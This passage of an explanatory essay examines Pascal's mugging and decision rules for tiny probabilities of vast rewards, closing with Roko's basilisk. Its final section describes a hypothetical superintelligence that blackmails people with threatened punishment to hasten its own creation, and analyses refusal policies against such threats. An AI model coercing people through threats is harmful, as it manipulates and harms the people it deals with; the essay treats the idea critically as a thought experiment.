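The offer breaks the symmetry by only 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. For a reward of 10¹⁸ days, that difference is worth a twentieth of a day, so Pascal should keep his wallet. For 10²¹ days, it is worth 50 days, so he should pay. However, this assumes that the last two possibilities remain exactly equal in probability. If someone else were 0.1% more likely to reward refusal than payment, this would outweigh the effect of the mugger's words, and Pascal should refuse.

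Yudkowsky is therefore right that we have no reason to expect an exact balance. But the imbalance needn't favour the mugger, and it may depend mostly on possibilities he never mentioned. Hiller and Hasan's stranger admits that some of these may "in some objective sense" be more likely than others, but says that Pascal has no reason to favour either set. This doesn't show that the two sets are equal, just as being unable to tell whether God exists doesn't make the chance one half. But Pascal can't calculate whether paying is better, so the mugger hasn't shown that Pascal should pay.

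For the hidden rewarder, even this small asymmetry is missing, because the agent never speaks for itself.

### Mugging yourself

If the bare possibility of a huge reward is enough reason to hand over your wallet, the argument doesn't require a mugger. Hájek and Jackson suggest picking a random person on the street. There is some chance that this person would give you vastly more than your wallet is worth in exchange for it, so by the same reasoning you should offer it, then do the same with the next person. They also point out that any of these people might instead cause you many days of misery, which makes it hard to tell whether the calculation would favor making the offer.

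You could be the victim of a Pascal's mugging without meeting a mugger, by imagining the offer and then paying. The hidden rewarder argument is similar, because you could invent the agent, its reward and the condition for receiving it. If you would reject an offer you made up, you should also reject the same offer from someone who has no more evidence than you do.

Yudkowsky's mugger tries a version of this by asking him to imagine seeing the sky open. Yudkowsky admits that he would then take the offer seriously. The mugger argues that Yudkowsky's present credence therefore can't be as tiny as he claims, since no amount of evidence a human brain could receive would overcome a prior that low. Yudkowsky answers that the mugger has to actually show him the evidence, because he would learn that his way of assigning priors was wrong only if he saw the sky open, not if he imagined it.

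The mugger also asks whether Yudkowsky could really make an unimaginably large number of statements like this one and be wrong only once. He couldn't, but knowing that he makes mistakes doesn't show that he has made one about this claim, so it is no reason to raise his credence in the mugger's story. The same argument would apply to every other story, and the credences would soon add up to more than 1.

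You need evidence even to single out a hypothesis to worry about. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 coin tosses. If somebody names one before you toss the coin, you can't rule it out, but you have no reason to give it more attention than any of the others. When the mugger asks how probable his own story is, he gets you to compare it only with the loss of your wallet. Similarly, asking whether you should believe in the hidden rewarder picks one agent over all those that might reward something else.

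Refusing to single out a hypothesis in this way is a good habit, but it doesn't fix the expected utility rule. Following the rule strictly means also including every hypothesis nobody has singled out, and if utility is unbounded and the prior is of de Blanc's kind, the sum doesn't converge.

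## Decision rules that resist tiny probabilities of vast rewards

Premise 5 is that you should choose the act with the greatest expected utility, however large the stakes and however small the probability. If you reject it, you may still want a rule for weighing risks. Philosophers have proposed several that would let you decline to bet on the hidden rewarder, but each has its own problems.

### Why maximise expected utility?

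A common defence of maximising expected utility is that it works well in the long run. If you take a great many independent bets, your average gain will very probably be close to their average expected utility.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, objects that the long-run defence of maximising expected utility depends on which bets you'll face. She imagines Satan offering to toss a coin for humanity every fifty years. If it lands heads, he will create a vast number of happy planets, but if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next toss. The coin is so biased that the chance of a single head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. Satan promises enough planets that accepting still has the greater expected utility, so Kosonen's Pascal accepts. Someone who refused every time would almost certainly do better in the long run, so in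 this case the long-run defence counts against maximising expected utility.

Believing in the hidden rewarder is a bet of this kind. You would make it only once, with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Even if you could bet on a thousand independent agents with the same odds, you would have about a 99.9% chance of losing all thousand bets.

The other main defence starts from axioms about preference. One of them, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Anyone who satisfies the full set chooses as if maximising expected utility. But Kosonen argues that the standard axioms also require utility to have an upper limit, so they can't justify a rule under which a large enough reward always outweighs its low probability.

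### Capping the value of a reward

De Blanc suggests bounding utility, which would cap the value of any reward. Suppose the hidden agent rewards belief with happy days, and *x* happy days have a utility of 100,000*x* / (*x* + 100,000). Small rewards are then worth about one unit a day, but no reward can be worth more than 100,000 units.

| Happy days | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 990 |
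| 100,000 | 50,000 |
| A billion | 99,990 |
| A trillion | 99,999.99 |

At a credence of one in a million, the promised billion happy days now add only 0.1 units to the expected utility of believing. Since believing still means giving up 1 unit, you should withhold belief. Your friend can't change this by promising more days, because even a googolplex would add no more than 0.1 units.

The result depends on where the cap is. With a cap of 10 billion units and a curve of the same shape, the expected reward would be about 909 units and you should believe. The expected utility rule doesn't specify which cap to use. A commenter on the forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* also points out that, even with a cap, you would give up some small amount for any promise you assign a positive credence. In the example, you would give up a tenth of a happy day for the hidden rewarder's promise.

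The main disadvantage of a cap is that you become almost indifferent to further gains once you are close to it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a choice between two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second gamble | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

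If 10¹⁰ years already takes you extremely close to the cap, you should choose the first gamble. That means giving up an even chance of a vastly longer life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery, a choice that involves no tiny probabilities.

A cap causes further trouble if it applies to the value of the whole world. If many wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world might be so close to the cap that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly improve it. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, since those galaxies have nothing to do with the people we could help.

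A cap on utility can even make outlandish stories more important. In one example, historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but they can't rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide its horrors. The utopians must choose between an act that benefits everyone alive if the records are true and one that benefits a few people if the records are fake. If the records are true, the world is already near the cap, so more benefits add almost nothing. The second act may therefore have the higher expected utility, even though it almost certainly does no good.

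A bounded utility function also needs a lower limit to protect against threats. This is harder to accept than an upper limit, because another year of agony seems no less bad after many others.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this idea and calls it "Nicolausian discounting". Nicholas Smith defends a similar principle, quoted by Hájek and Jackson, that for any gamble there is some positive probability below which a fully rational person need not consider outcomes.

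With a threshold of one in 100,000, you would treat the one-in-a-million chance that the hidden rewarder exists as zero. Believing would then lose you 1 unit and gain you nothing, however large the promised reward. Someone whose credence was above the threshold would still have to calculate the expected value of believing.

#### Where to put the threshold

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests ignoring an outcome if you would expect it to happen less than once in all the similar bets you could make in your lifetime. If you accepted a bet with a 10⁻²¹ chance of success every second for 60 years, you would make about 1.9 billion bets and almost certainly never win. But most people can expect fewer than one serious car crash in a lifetime, so by this standard they needn't wear seat belts. The post accepts that the standard should be stricter but doesn't settle by how much.

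Any sharp threshold also gives enormous importance to tiny differences. One commenter considers a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years on average. Under such a rule, someone who expects to live for 80 years should ignore it, but if it happened every 79.99 years, they should devote their life to preventing it. Similarly, with a threshold of one in 100,000, you would refuse to give up one unit for a reward of any size if its probability were a trillionth of a percent below the threshold.

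#### How to divide the outcomes

The rule also depends on how you describe what might happen. The commenter with the 80-year example also imagines that an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Each risk is small enough to ignore, but if the risks are independent, you have about a 63% chance of getting at least one disease.

If a rule ignores probabilities below some threshold, whether it ignores the hidden rewarder can depend on how you group the possibilities. Suppose you take a thousand such agents seriously, at most one exists, and your credence in each is one in a million. If you list them separately, each falls below the threshold. If you group the same agents together as "some hidden agent rewards me", the probability is one in a thousand, which is well above it.

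Beckstead and Thomas point out that a rule of ignoring very improbable outcomes can end up ignoring every outcome if you divide them finely enough. Ten years of happy life, for example, could go in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely. They describe a better version of the rule, called tail discounting, in which you order the possible results of a choice from worst to best and ignore a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. How finely you divide the results then makes no difference, because you group them by how good they are.

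Tail discounting gives the same answer about the basic wager. The reward is in the top slice, so you set it aside, and withholding belief is better by 1 unit. If believing had no downside, the two options would tie, and the reward would then count in favour of belief.

Even this version may fail if the probabilities are larger. Suppose you think an agent has a 50% chance of rewarding you if you don't believe, and a 50.0001% chance if you do. Neither probability is small, so you don't ignore the reward. The increase is one in a million, as in the basic sum, and is again worth 1,000 units. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that almost every real choice of this sort involves a small difference between ordinary probabilities. Your vote, for instance, slightly changes your candidate's chance of winning, but the candidate could usually win or lose without it.

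#### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that each look good to you but together leave you certain to be worse off. Kosonen argues that one kind, the Independence Money Pump, is a difficult problem for anyone who ignores probabilities below some small threshold. It works because a probability can be above the threshold at one time and below it at another.

This version uses illustrative numbers and a threshold of one in 100,000. Ticket A gives you a one-in-10,000 chance of a million units. Ticket B gives you 10 units for certain. You prefer A, because its chance is above the threshold and its expected value is 100 units. But whichever ticket you hold is worthless unless you first win a draw, and you have a 1% chance of winning it.

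1. You start with ticket A. Before the draw, your overall chance of the million units is one in a million, so you ignore it and treat A as worthless. Ticket B has a 1% chance of paying 10 units, which is worth 0.1 units, so you pay 0.05 units to swap A for B.
2. If you lose the draw, you have nothing and are down 0.05 units.
3. If you win the draw, A has a one-in-10,000 chance again, and you prefer it to B. You pay 1 unit to swap back.

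If you win the draw, you have A but are 1.05 units poorer, and if you lose, you have nothing and are 0.05 units poorer. Either way, you would have been better off never trading.

Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose you can choose either ticket for free after winning the draw. You know you would choose A, which you now treat as worthless, so you would pay 0.05 units for a contract that gives you B instead, even though you could have chosen B for free.

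Kosonen discusses resolute choice as one reply, which means making a plan and sticking to it. You would plan to choose B after the draw and then do so, even though by then you would prefer A. How serious the problem is therefore depends partly on whether it is rational to stick to a plan you no longer like.

Hájek and Jackson name Isaacs and Cibinel among the other critics of Smith's principle. According to Tarsney, Cibinel shows that simple discounting must either give great weight to tiny probabilities or allow cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

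### Ignoring outlandish possibilities

Other philosophers would ignore possibilities because they are far-fetched, whatever their probability. Hájek and Jackson list Monton, Smith, Kaczmarek and Eric Schwitzgebel among those who have explored this idea. This approach could let you ignore an invisible agent that rewards belief but still consider an equally improbable car crash.

It is hard to say what makes something far-fetched. If "far-fetched" just means very improbable, the rule is the same as the previous one. If it means strange-sounding, the rule would have led people to ignore some ideas that turned out to be true, such as continental drift. Franklin's requirement that a hypothesis have some support before it affects a decision is more useful.

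People will still disagree about particular cases. Hájek and Jackson note that this kind of rule wouldn't release many who doubt that God exists from Pascal's original wager, because they don't find the idea far-fetched. The rule may also create an awkward jump when a far-fetched idea gains its first piece of support. If you suddenly had to multiply a still tiny probability by a billion units, the problem would return.

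### Requiring only stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a more permissive rule, under which you should reject stochastically dominated options and may choose any of the others. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives you at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

In the basic wager, neither option dominates:

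| Chance of ending up with at least | If you believe | If you withhold belief |
|---|---|---|
| −1 unit | 1 | 1 |
| 0 units | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 10⁹ − 1 units | 10⁻⁶ | 0 |

Withholding belief is more likely to get you at least 0 units, and believing is more likely to get you the reward, so you may do either. This conclusion contradicts premise 5, that you must believe, but doesn't imply that believers are irrational.

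If believing required no sacrifice, the two options would be equally likely to get you at least 0 units, and only believing could get you the billion. Believing would then stochastically dominate, so you would have to believe. This holds even if an opposite rewarder might give the same reward for withholding belief, as long as it is less probable than the hidden rewarder. Stochastic dominance compares only the overall chances, and believing gives you the higher chance of the billion. Ordinary dominance doesn't rank the options in this case, because withholding belief is better if the opposite rewarder exists.

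#### How uncertainty about everything else matters

The basic table leaves out gains and losses that don't depend on your decision. Tarsney gives the example of a woman choosing an investment for her retirement. She cares about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on her other assets, and she doesn't know what those will be worth. He calls this background uncertainty, and it can make an option dominate alternatives that it otherwise wouldn't.

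Believing stochastically dominates not believing if, for every threshold of total value, believing is more likely to raise your total above the threshold than to drop it below. Believing drops your total below a threshold if there is no agent and you would otherwise have exceeded it by less than the one unit that believing loses you. It raises your total above the threshold if the agent exists and you would otherwise have fallen short by less than the reward.

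Suppose you have an even chance of being below some mark. If the reward is large enough to lift you over it from wherever you are, the chance that the agent does so is half of one in a million, or one in two million. Believing raises your chance of reaching the mark if your uncertainty is so wide that the chance of passing it by less than one unit is only one in ten million, but lowers it if your uncertainty is narrower and the chance of passing so narrowly is one in a thousand. To dominate, believing has to help at very low marks too, so the probabilities of very bad totals must shrink slowly as the totals get worse.

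Suppose you care only about how many happy days you have, and that without the hidden rewarder you will have between 0 and 30,000. There must be some number of days that you have at least about a one-in-30,000 chance of reaching exactly, so that losing a day by believing would leave you short of it. That chance is much higher than the one-in-a-million chance of the reward, so believing doesn't dominate and you may refuse.

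The answer may differ for someone who cares about the total value in the world. Tarsney thinks such people should be extremely uncertain about how much value already exists. If their uncertainty spans many millions of units and falls away slowly enough, then in the basic case they might have to believe.

A larger reward doesn't help the defender much, because the chance that it lifts you over any given level of value can never exceed your credence in the agent. If that credence were one in a quadrillion, believing would dominate only if your uncertainty spanned roughly a quadrillion units. Tarsney's rule therefore requires a bet in fewer situations as the bet's probability shrinks, without using a fixed threshold.

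The rule has two disadvantages. First, it requires very little when background uncertainty is low. You could refuse to give up 1 unit for a 99% chance of a million, because refusing is more likely to leave you with at least what you have now. Second, your uncertainty about distant galaxies might determine whether you must accept a bet here, which is similar to one of the objections to a cap. Tarsney acknowledges that this seems implausible at first, but defends it.

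### Giving small chances less weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory adds a function, *r*, for a person's attitude to risk. If you have a probability *p* of getting a prize and otherwise get nothing, you multiply the prize's utility by *r*(*p*) instead of *p*. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². A one-in-a-million chance then has a weight of one in a trillion, so the hidden rewarder's billion units are worth only 0.001 units and withholding belief is the better choice.

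But a reward of 10¹³ units would be worth 10 units after the same weighting, and belief would again be the better option. As Beckstead and Thomas observe, caution about risk only increases the reward that a hidden agent has to offer. To block every offer, the rule would also have to cap utility or give small probabilities zero weight, which brings back the problems with those rules.

### The case for fanaticism

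In this debate, fanaticism is the view that for any sure finite good and any positive probability, however tiny, that probability of getting some larger finite good is better than the sure one. Beckstead and Thomas call almost the same view recklessness. Most people find fanaticism hard to believe, but the alternatives may be worse.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" begins with someone on their deathbed. God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

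| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About one half |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | About one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. A theory of how to value such gambles has three options:

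- It can be reckless and recommend a tiny chance of something vast over a sure good.
- It can be timid, which means that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the reward, however large.
- It can reject transitivity, so that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

We can work out where the rules above would stop, using the same numbers as before but measuring the cap in years.

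| Rule | Trades accepted | Probability of surviving the night |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life | All 50,000 | Less than one in 10²¹ |
| Risk-weighting with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | All 50,000 | Less than one in 10²¹ |
| Ignoring chances below one in 100,000 | 11,507 | About one in 100,000 |
| Utility capped at 100,000 | 8 | 99.2% |
| Stochastic dominance, no background uncertainty | Any number | Depends on the person |

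Ignoring small probabilities gives very little protection here, because it stops the trades only when death is already almost certain. The cap gives a much more sensible result, a 99.2% chance of 100 million years. But someone with this cap would refuse the ninth trade even if the devil offered a googolplex of years, because no number of extra years could make up for the small extra risk.

In reply to the defense that 100 million years is too much to risk, Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories also refuse such gambles when the reward at stake is unlikely. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and will save 1,000 people if it is. You can modify it to save 10,000 people instead, except that one time in a hundred it will malfunction and save only 999. The modification seems clearly worth making. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts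 one from the smaller. After a thousand modifications, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and save nobody if the machine malfunctions. A timid theory might rank this machine below the original, and it would then have to reject one of the modifications or give up transitivity.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) goes further and argues that we should accept fanaticism. He says that people who reject it have to turn down attractive trades like the devil's early ones. They also have to either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or care absurdly about tiny differences in probability. Their rankings will depend on events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, and will often fail to match the rankings they already know they would make if they learned more.

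The last of these comes from Wilkinson's example of the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know little. Suppose you reject fanaticism and don't think that a particular risky gamble is better than a safe one. Wilkinson shows that your uncertainty about how many people lived well in the Indus Valley could make the risky gamble stochastically dominate the safe one, as Tarsney describes, so you would have to prefer it. But you know that if you learned the truth through years of research, you would no longer prefer it, whatever the truth was. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

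### Principles that pull both ways

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds that the principles behind two arguments for fanaticism can also be used against it. One of these principles is separability, the idea that what happens in a distant galaxy you can't affect should make no difference to which of your options is better. Beckstead and Thomas use cases like this to argue against timid theories.

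Russell tests separability using a coin that you toss until it lands heads. Gamble W creates 2 happy lives if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities, but each creates one life fewer in every case (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is therefore better than either X or Y. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there.

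But an extra coin can link the gambles so that this is false. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one less than twice what W creates. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. These are the results if the extra coin lands heads:

| First head in the main series | W | X | Y | W + W | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Second toss | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
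| Third toss | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

X and Y keep their original probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so the pair can't be worse. If only the number of happy lives matters, we have to give up either separability or stochastic dominance, and Russell thinks we should keep stochastic dominance.

He also examines Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley. It assumes that if one option wouldn't be better than another after you learned more, whatever you learned, then it isn't better now. Fanaticism violates this principle too. A fanatic can construct a gamble that is better than every one of its possible results, as W is for someone who maximises the expected number of lives. If there are two independent gambles like this, and the second is slightly better than the first, then learning the second's result always reverses the ranking, because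 the first gamble, still unresolved, is better than any result the second could yield.

Russell concludes that the situation is "unstable". The general forms of these principles count against fanaticism, while restricted versions support it. A restricted version could be the true one, but someone who defends fanaticism this way has to explain why the restriction isn't just a way of avoiding counterexamples.

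Tarsney (2023) finds a similar difficulty with the opposite view, that it is always irrational to make a substantial sacrifice for a sufficiently small increase in the chance of an enormous good. If this view applies to small increases from any starting probability, it conflicts with three modest principles: that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, that you should prefer options which are better in a very basic sense, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt a middle position, in which rationality may let you leave some of these options unranked. You would then not have to take the long shot, or consider it a mistake to do so.

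Another response is to stop looking for a formula that works everywhere. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, Schwitzgebel argues that decision theory fails when values are huge, and that we can sometimes ignore it without being irrational. People made decisions long before anyone invented it. This is enough to resist the hidden rewarder, but it gives us no general method for deciding when decision theory has failed.

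### What makes an argument Pascalian?

We take many precautions that we will almost certainly never need, such as insuring a house against fire. If the hidden-rewarder argument differs from these cases, it may be because the agent's existence is too improbable or because we have too little reason to accept the probability assigned to it.

Kaczmarek's example of a warlord helps to separate these explanations. The warlord will release her medicine if you pay her and it snows in Los Angeles. Suppose the chance of snow is one in a million and the medicine would save three million children. A small payment would then save three lives in expectation, and paying seems reasonable. But this is the same probability that we gave the hidden rewarder. Hájek and Jackson doubt that any probability threshold would sort such cases correctly, and none could if the probabilities were equal.

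The chance of snow has much better support than the chance of a hidden rewarder. Weather records show how often it snows in Los Angeles, and a forecast could raise or lower the estimate before you paid. The warlord has the medicine and has stated her terms. But we chose one in a million for the hidden rewarder as an illustration, and no observation could make that figure more accurate. Raising it to one in a hundred would get it past most thresholds without making the argument any better.

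Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a harder case, because the mugger uses genuine research. In a pub, he shows a descendant of Pascal academic work on the future of humanity. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there could be ten quadrillion future lives. The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He claims that the brewery that makes the descendant's beer is also developing the only vaccine, but is £2 short on its electricity bill. If the descendant buys him a pint, he says, the brewery can finish its work.

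Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the story about the brewery one in a million if the plague is real. Together these make one in a quadrillion:

10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 expected lives

He objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway. Even with that discount, the expected benefit is a tenth of a life for the price of a pint, so he buys it.

The research gives Pascal some reason to think that the future could contain ten quadrillion people, but no reason to think that his £2 would save them. He got his probability of one in a quadrillion by multiplying two guesses. If each guess were a thousand times too high, the expected benefit would be a million times smaller than he calculated. He also hasn't considered whether the money might do equal harm, for instance by funding a brewery that was secretly developing the plague.

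The same distinction applies to serious work on preventing human extinction. The size of the future can't by itself show that a project is worth funding. Someone proposing to monitor new diseases could cite past outbreaks and show how earlier detection would have helped. The estimated effect might be very small and very uncertain, but it would rest on that evidence rather than on the amount at stake, and new evidence could correct it.

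Balfour's mugger also warns Pascal that every action might slightly change the risk of extinction. Driving to one shop, for example, might lead to a collision with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally strange story about the other shop, whose orange packaging might make a future leader more aggressive. The mugger replies that the two stories needn't be equally probable, and that with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference in probability should determine where Pascal shops.

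He is right about the expected utility rule, but Pascal has no way to find out which shop is safer. His errors in estimating the difference would be far larger than the difference itself, so he would be as likely to choose the wrong shop as the right one. If he demands better support for such estimates before acting on them, he can buy his groceries in the ordinary way without claiming that the risks are exactly equal.

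People can still doubt whether to act on a small probability when it is well supported. Nobody disputes the exact odds on the devil's tickets, yet most people wouldn't trade a certain year of life for the last ticket. Their reluctance must come from how small the probability is, and fanatics and their critics disagree about whether that is a good reason to refuse. This disagreement applies to the hidden rewarder only if someone can first give a reason for putting its probability at one in a million rather than one in a trillion, or for thinking it more probable than an agent that rewards the opposite.

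## Superintelligences and simulators as the hidden agent

The hidden agent could be a future computer system far more intelligent than people, or someone running our world as a computer simulation, rather than a supernatural being. Either could be powerful enough to reward or punish us, and there are ordinary reasons to think either might exist, so premise 1 may have better support in these versions of the argument.

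### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument on Less Wrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded. Roko considered what might happen if people eventually built a benevolent superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than any human. It could prevent a great deal of harm, so the sooner it existed, the more good it would do. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to give more.

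According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, the argument is named after a legendary reptile whose glance can kill, because merely hearing about this AI was supposed to put you at risk. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered the argument, since they had a better chance of predicting what it would do.

People often retell the argument as a reason to help build the AI. In that form it has six premises:

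1. People may one day build a superintelligence that would want to have existed sooner.
2. It will be able to find out who knew that it was possible and what they did about it.
3. It will severely punish those who knew and didn't help, because the prospect of punishment gives people a reason to help.
4. You can predict its behaviour well enough for its decision to punish to influence your decision now.
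5. No other future agent would punish you just as much for helping.
6. You should choose the act with the greatest expected utility, however small the probabilities.

Roko concluded instead that nobody should build an AI that reasons like this. When another user objected that threats of torture would make people want to stop the project, he agreed and took their side.

The table compares this argument with the hidden-rewarder argument.

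| Premise of the wager | Hidden rewarder | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Positive probability | It may exist now | People may build it later |
| 2. Silence is no evidence against it | It hides | It doesn't exist yet |
| 3. No rival offsets the payoff | No agent pays as much for withholding belief | No future AI punishes people as much for helping |
| 4. You can do what it wants | You must believe without evidence | You must give money or work |
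| 5. Maximise expected utility | A vast reward outweighs a small cost | A vast punishment outweighs the cost of helping |
| Added premise | None | Its decision to punish can influence you before it exists |

An AI that doesn't exist yet can't send signs, so its silence today isn't evidence about whether anyone will ever build it. But we can learn how likely it is in other ways, such as by following progress in AI research. If people build a superintelligence and it punishes nobody, that will be strong evidence against the threat, whereas no such test is possible for a perfectly hidden agent.

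Helping is also easier than believing. You can donate money to a project you think will almost certainly fail, so most of the difficulties with believing for a reward don't arise.

Another difference is that people's responses help determine whether the basilisk ever exists, whereas the hidden rewarder either exists or doesn't, whatever people do. If everyone refused to build an AI that punishes people, no such AI would exist to carry out the threat. Someone who gives in makes the punishment slightly more likely for everyone who doesn't.

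Even if you think a superintelligence is likely, you need a separate estimate of the chance that it would punish people for not helping. If there is an even chance that people will build one, and one in 500,000 such systems would do this, the probability of the basilisk is one in a million.

### The ban

Yudkowsky replied to Roko with an angry comment, deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for about five years. In the comment, he objected that the post might give people nightmares and that thinking about such threats in enough detail might give a distant superintelligence a motive to carry them out, though he doubted anyone knew enough detail for this to happen.

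Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's scenario, and that it was obvious to him that an AI acting on humanity's considered values would not torture people for hearing about an idea. He was shocked that somebody who thought he had discovered an idea that would harm its readers had immediately published it. He also worried that some other version of the idea might work. He called his outburst foolish.

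The ban drew attention to the argument while preventing Less Wrong's users from explaining what they thought of it. In 2014, the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and claimed that at least some of the site's members accepted its assumptions. According to the Alignment Forum, users had generally rejected the argument, and the publications that reported serious concern about it offered no evidence except the moderation. But *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article on how the argument draws on older religious reasoning, says that the post caused "uproar and anxiety" on Less Wrong. Both accounts could be right, since a post can upset people who don't accept its conclusion.

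### Punishing after the fact

Less Wrong users immediately raised the most obvious objection, that a rational AI wouldn't carry out the threat. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so punishing them would use up resources without making it exist any earlier. You can work this out now, so you can ignore the threat.

This objection relies on causal decision theory, under which an agent should consider only what its choice will cause. Some philosophers reject that theory because of cases like this prisoner's dilemma. You and another player each choose to cooperate or defect. You get $10 each if you both cooperate and $1 each if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, you get more by defecting.

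Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you and will choose whatever you choose. You will get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect, so cooperating seems better. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice. Yudkowsky proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, under which agents can cooperate if each knows that the other reasons in the same way. The agents don't have to meet or even live at the same time.

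Roko noticed that this link might also make threats possible. In the Alignment Forum's illustration, Alice lives before Bob exists but knows exactly how his program works. The program will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to leave the money, even though he has never communicated with her.

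If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't punish Alice, because punishment couldn't change a choice she had already made. Alice could see this in his program and keep her money. The threat works only if Bob's decision procedure makes him carry it out and Alice can tell that it does.

Yudkowsky thinks the need for this knowledge is a much bigger obstacle for the basilisk. Any AI that wanted to influence you with a threat would prefer that you believe the threat and that it not have to carry it out. To rule this out, you would need to know its reasoning in great detail. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. Reading about the basilisk doesn't give you this knowledge, because a short description of an AI that punishes people is nothing like Bob's program.

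### A policy of refusal

Even someone who could predict the AI perfectly could defend themselves with a policy of never acting on threats of a certain kind, whatever the agent threatens. In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky recommended accepting mutually beneficial trades with distant agents and ignoring all their blackmail attempts. He thought this arrangement was obviously stable but admitted that he couldn't yet prove it formally.

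A simple model shows why refusing could work. Let *b* be the probability that you help if the agent's policy is not to punish, and *a* the probability that you help if its policy is to punish. Your help is worth *B* to the agent, and punishing you costs it *k*. A policy of punishing is worthwhile for the agent only if:

(*a* − *b*) × *B* > (1 − *a*) × *k*

The left side is the agent's expected gain from the threat, and the right side is its expected loss from carrying it out. Suppose the agent gains 100 units from your help and loses 1 unit by punishing you.

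| Your situation | *b* | *a* | Agent's expected gain | Agent's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can predict its policy, and threats often work on you | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 |
| You can't predict its policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| You can predict its policy, but you ignore threats | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Ignorance and refusal both protect you from an agent that punishes only to influence people. In either case, its policy doesn't change what you do, so it gains nothing by punishing you.

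However, refusal works only if the agent can predict you well. Suppose it has to settle its policy while unsure whether you would refuse, and you would help only if its threat worked. With the same figures, the threat is worthwhile if the agent thinks you are more than about 1% likely to give in. Intending to refuse is no use if the agent can't detect your intention or doubts that you would keep to it.

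Other people's behaviour can also matter, because an agent might adopt a single rule for everyone instead of predicting each person separately. If 2% of people give in, the agent gains an average of 2 units per person from the rule and loses 0.98. It would then punish the other 98%, including people who had sincerely committed to refusing. Your refusal protects you only if the agent treats you individually or almost everyone else refuses too.

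Refusal also fails against an agent that values punishment for its own sake, because predicting that you would refuse gives it no reason to spare you. The agent might be cruel, or it might think that people who didn't help deserve to suffer. Either way, it wants to punish you, so *k* is negative and the policy is worthwhile even if *a* and *b* are equal.

The case for appeasing such an agent still depends on its probability and its rivals. A vindictive AI might punish people who didn't help to create it, but another might punish those who helped to create something dangerous or who encouraged blackmail by giving in. As with the opposite rewarder, the wager supports helping only if the first kind of AI is more likely by a large enough margin.

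#### Does this apply to rewards?

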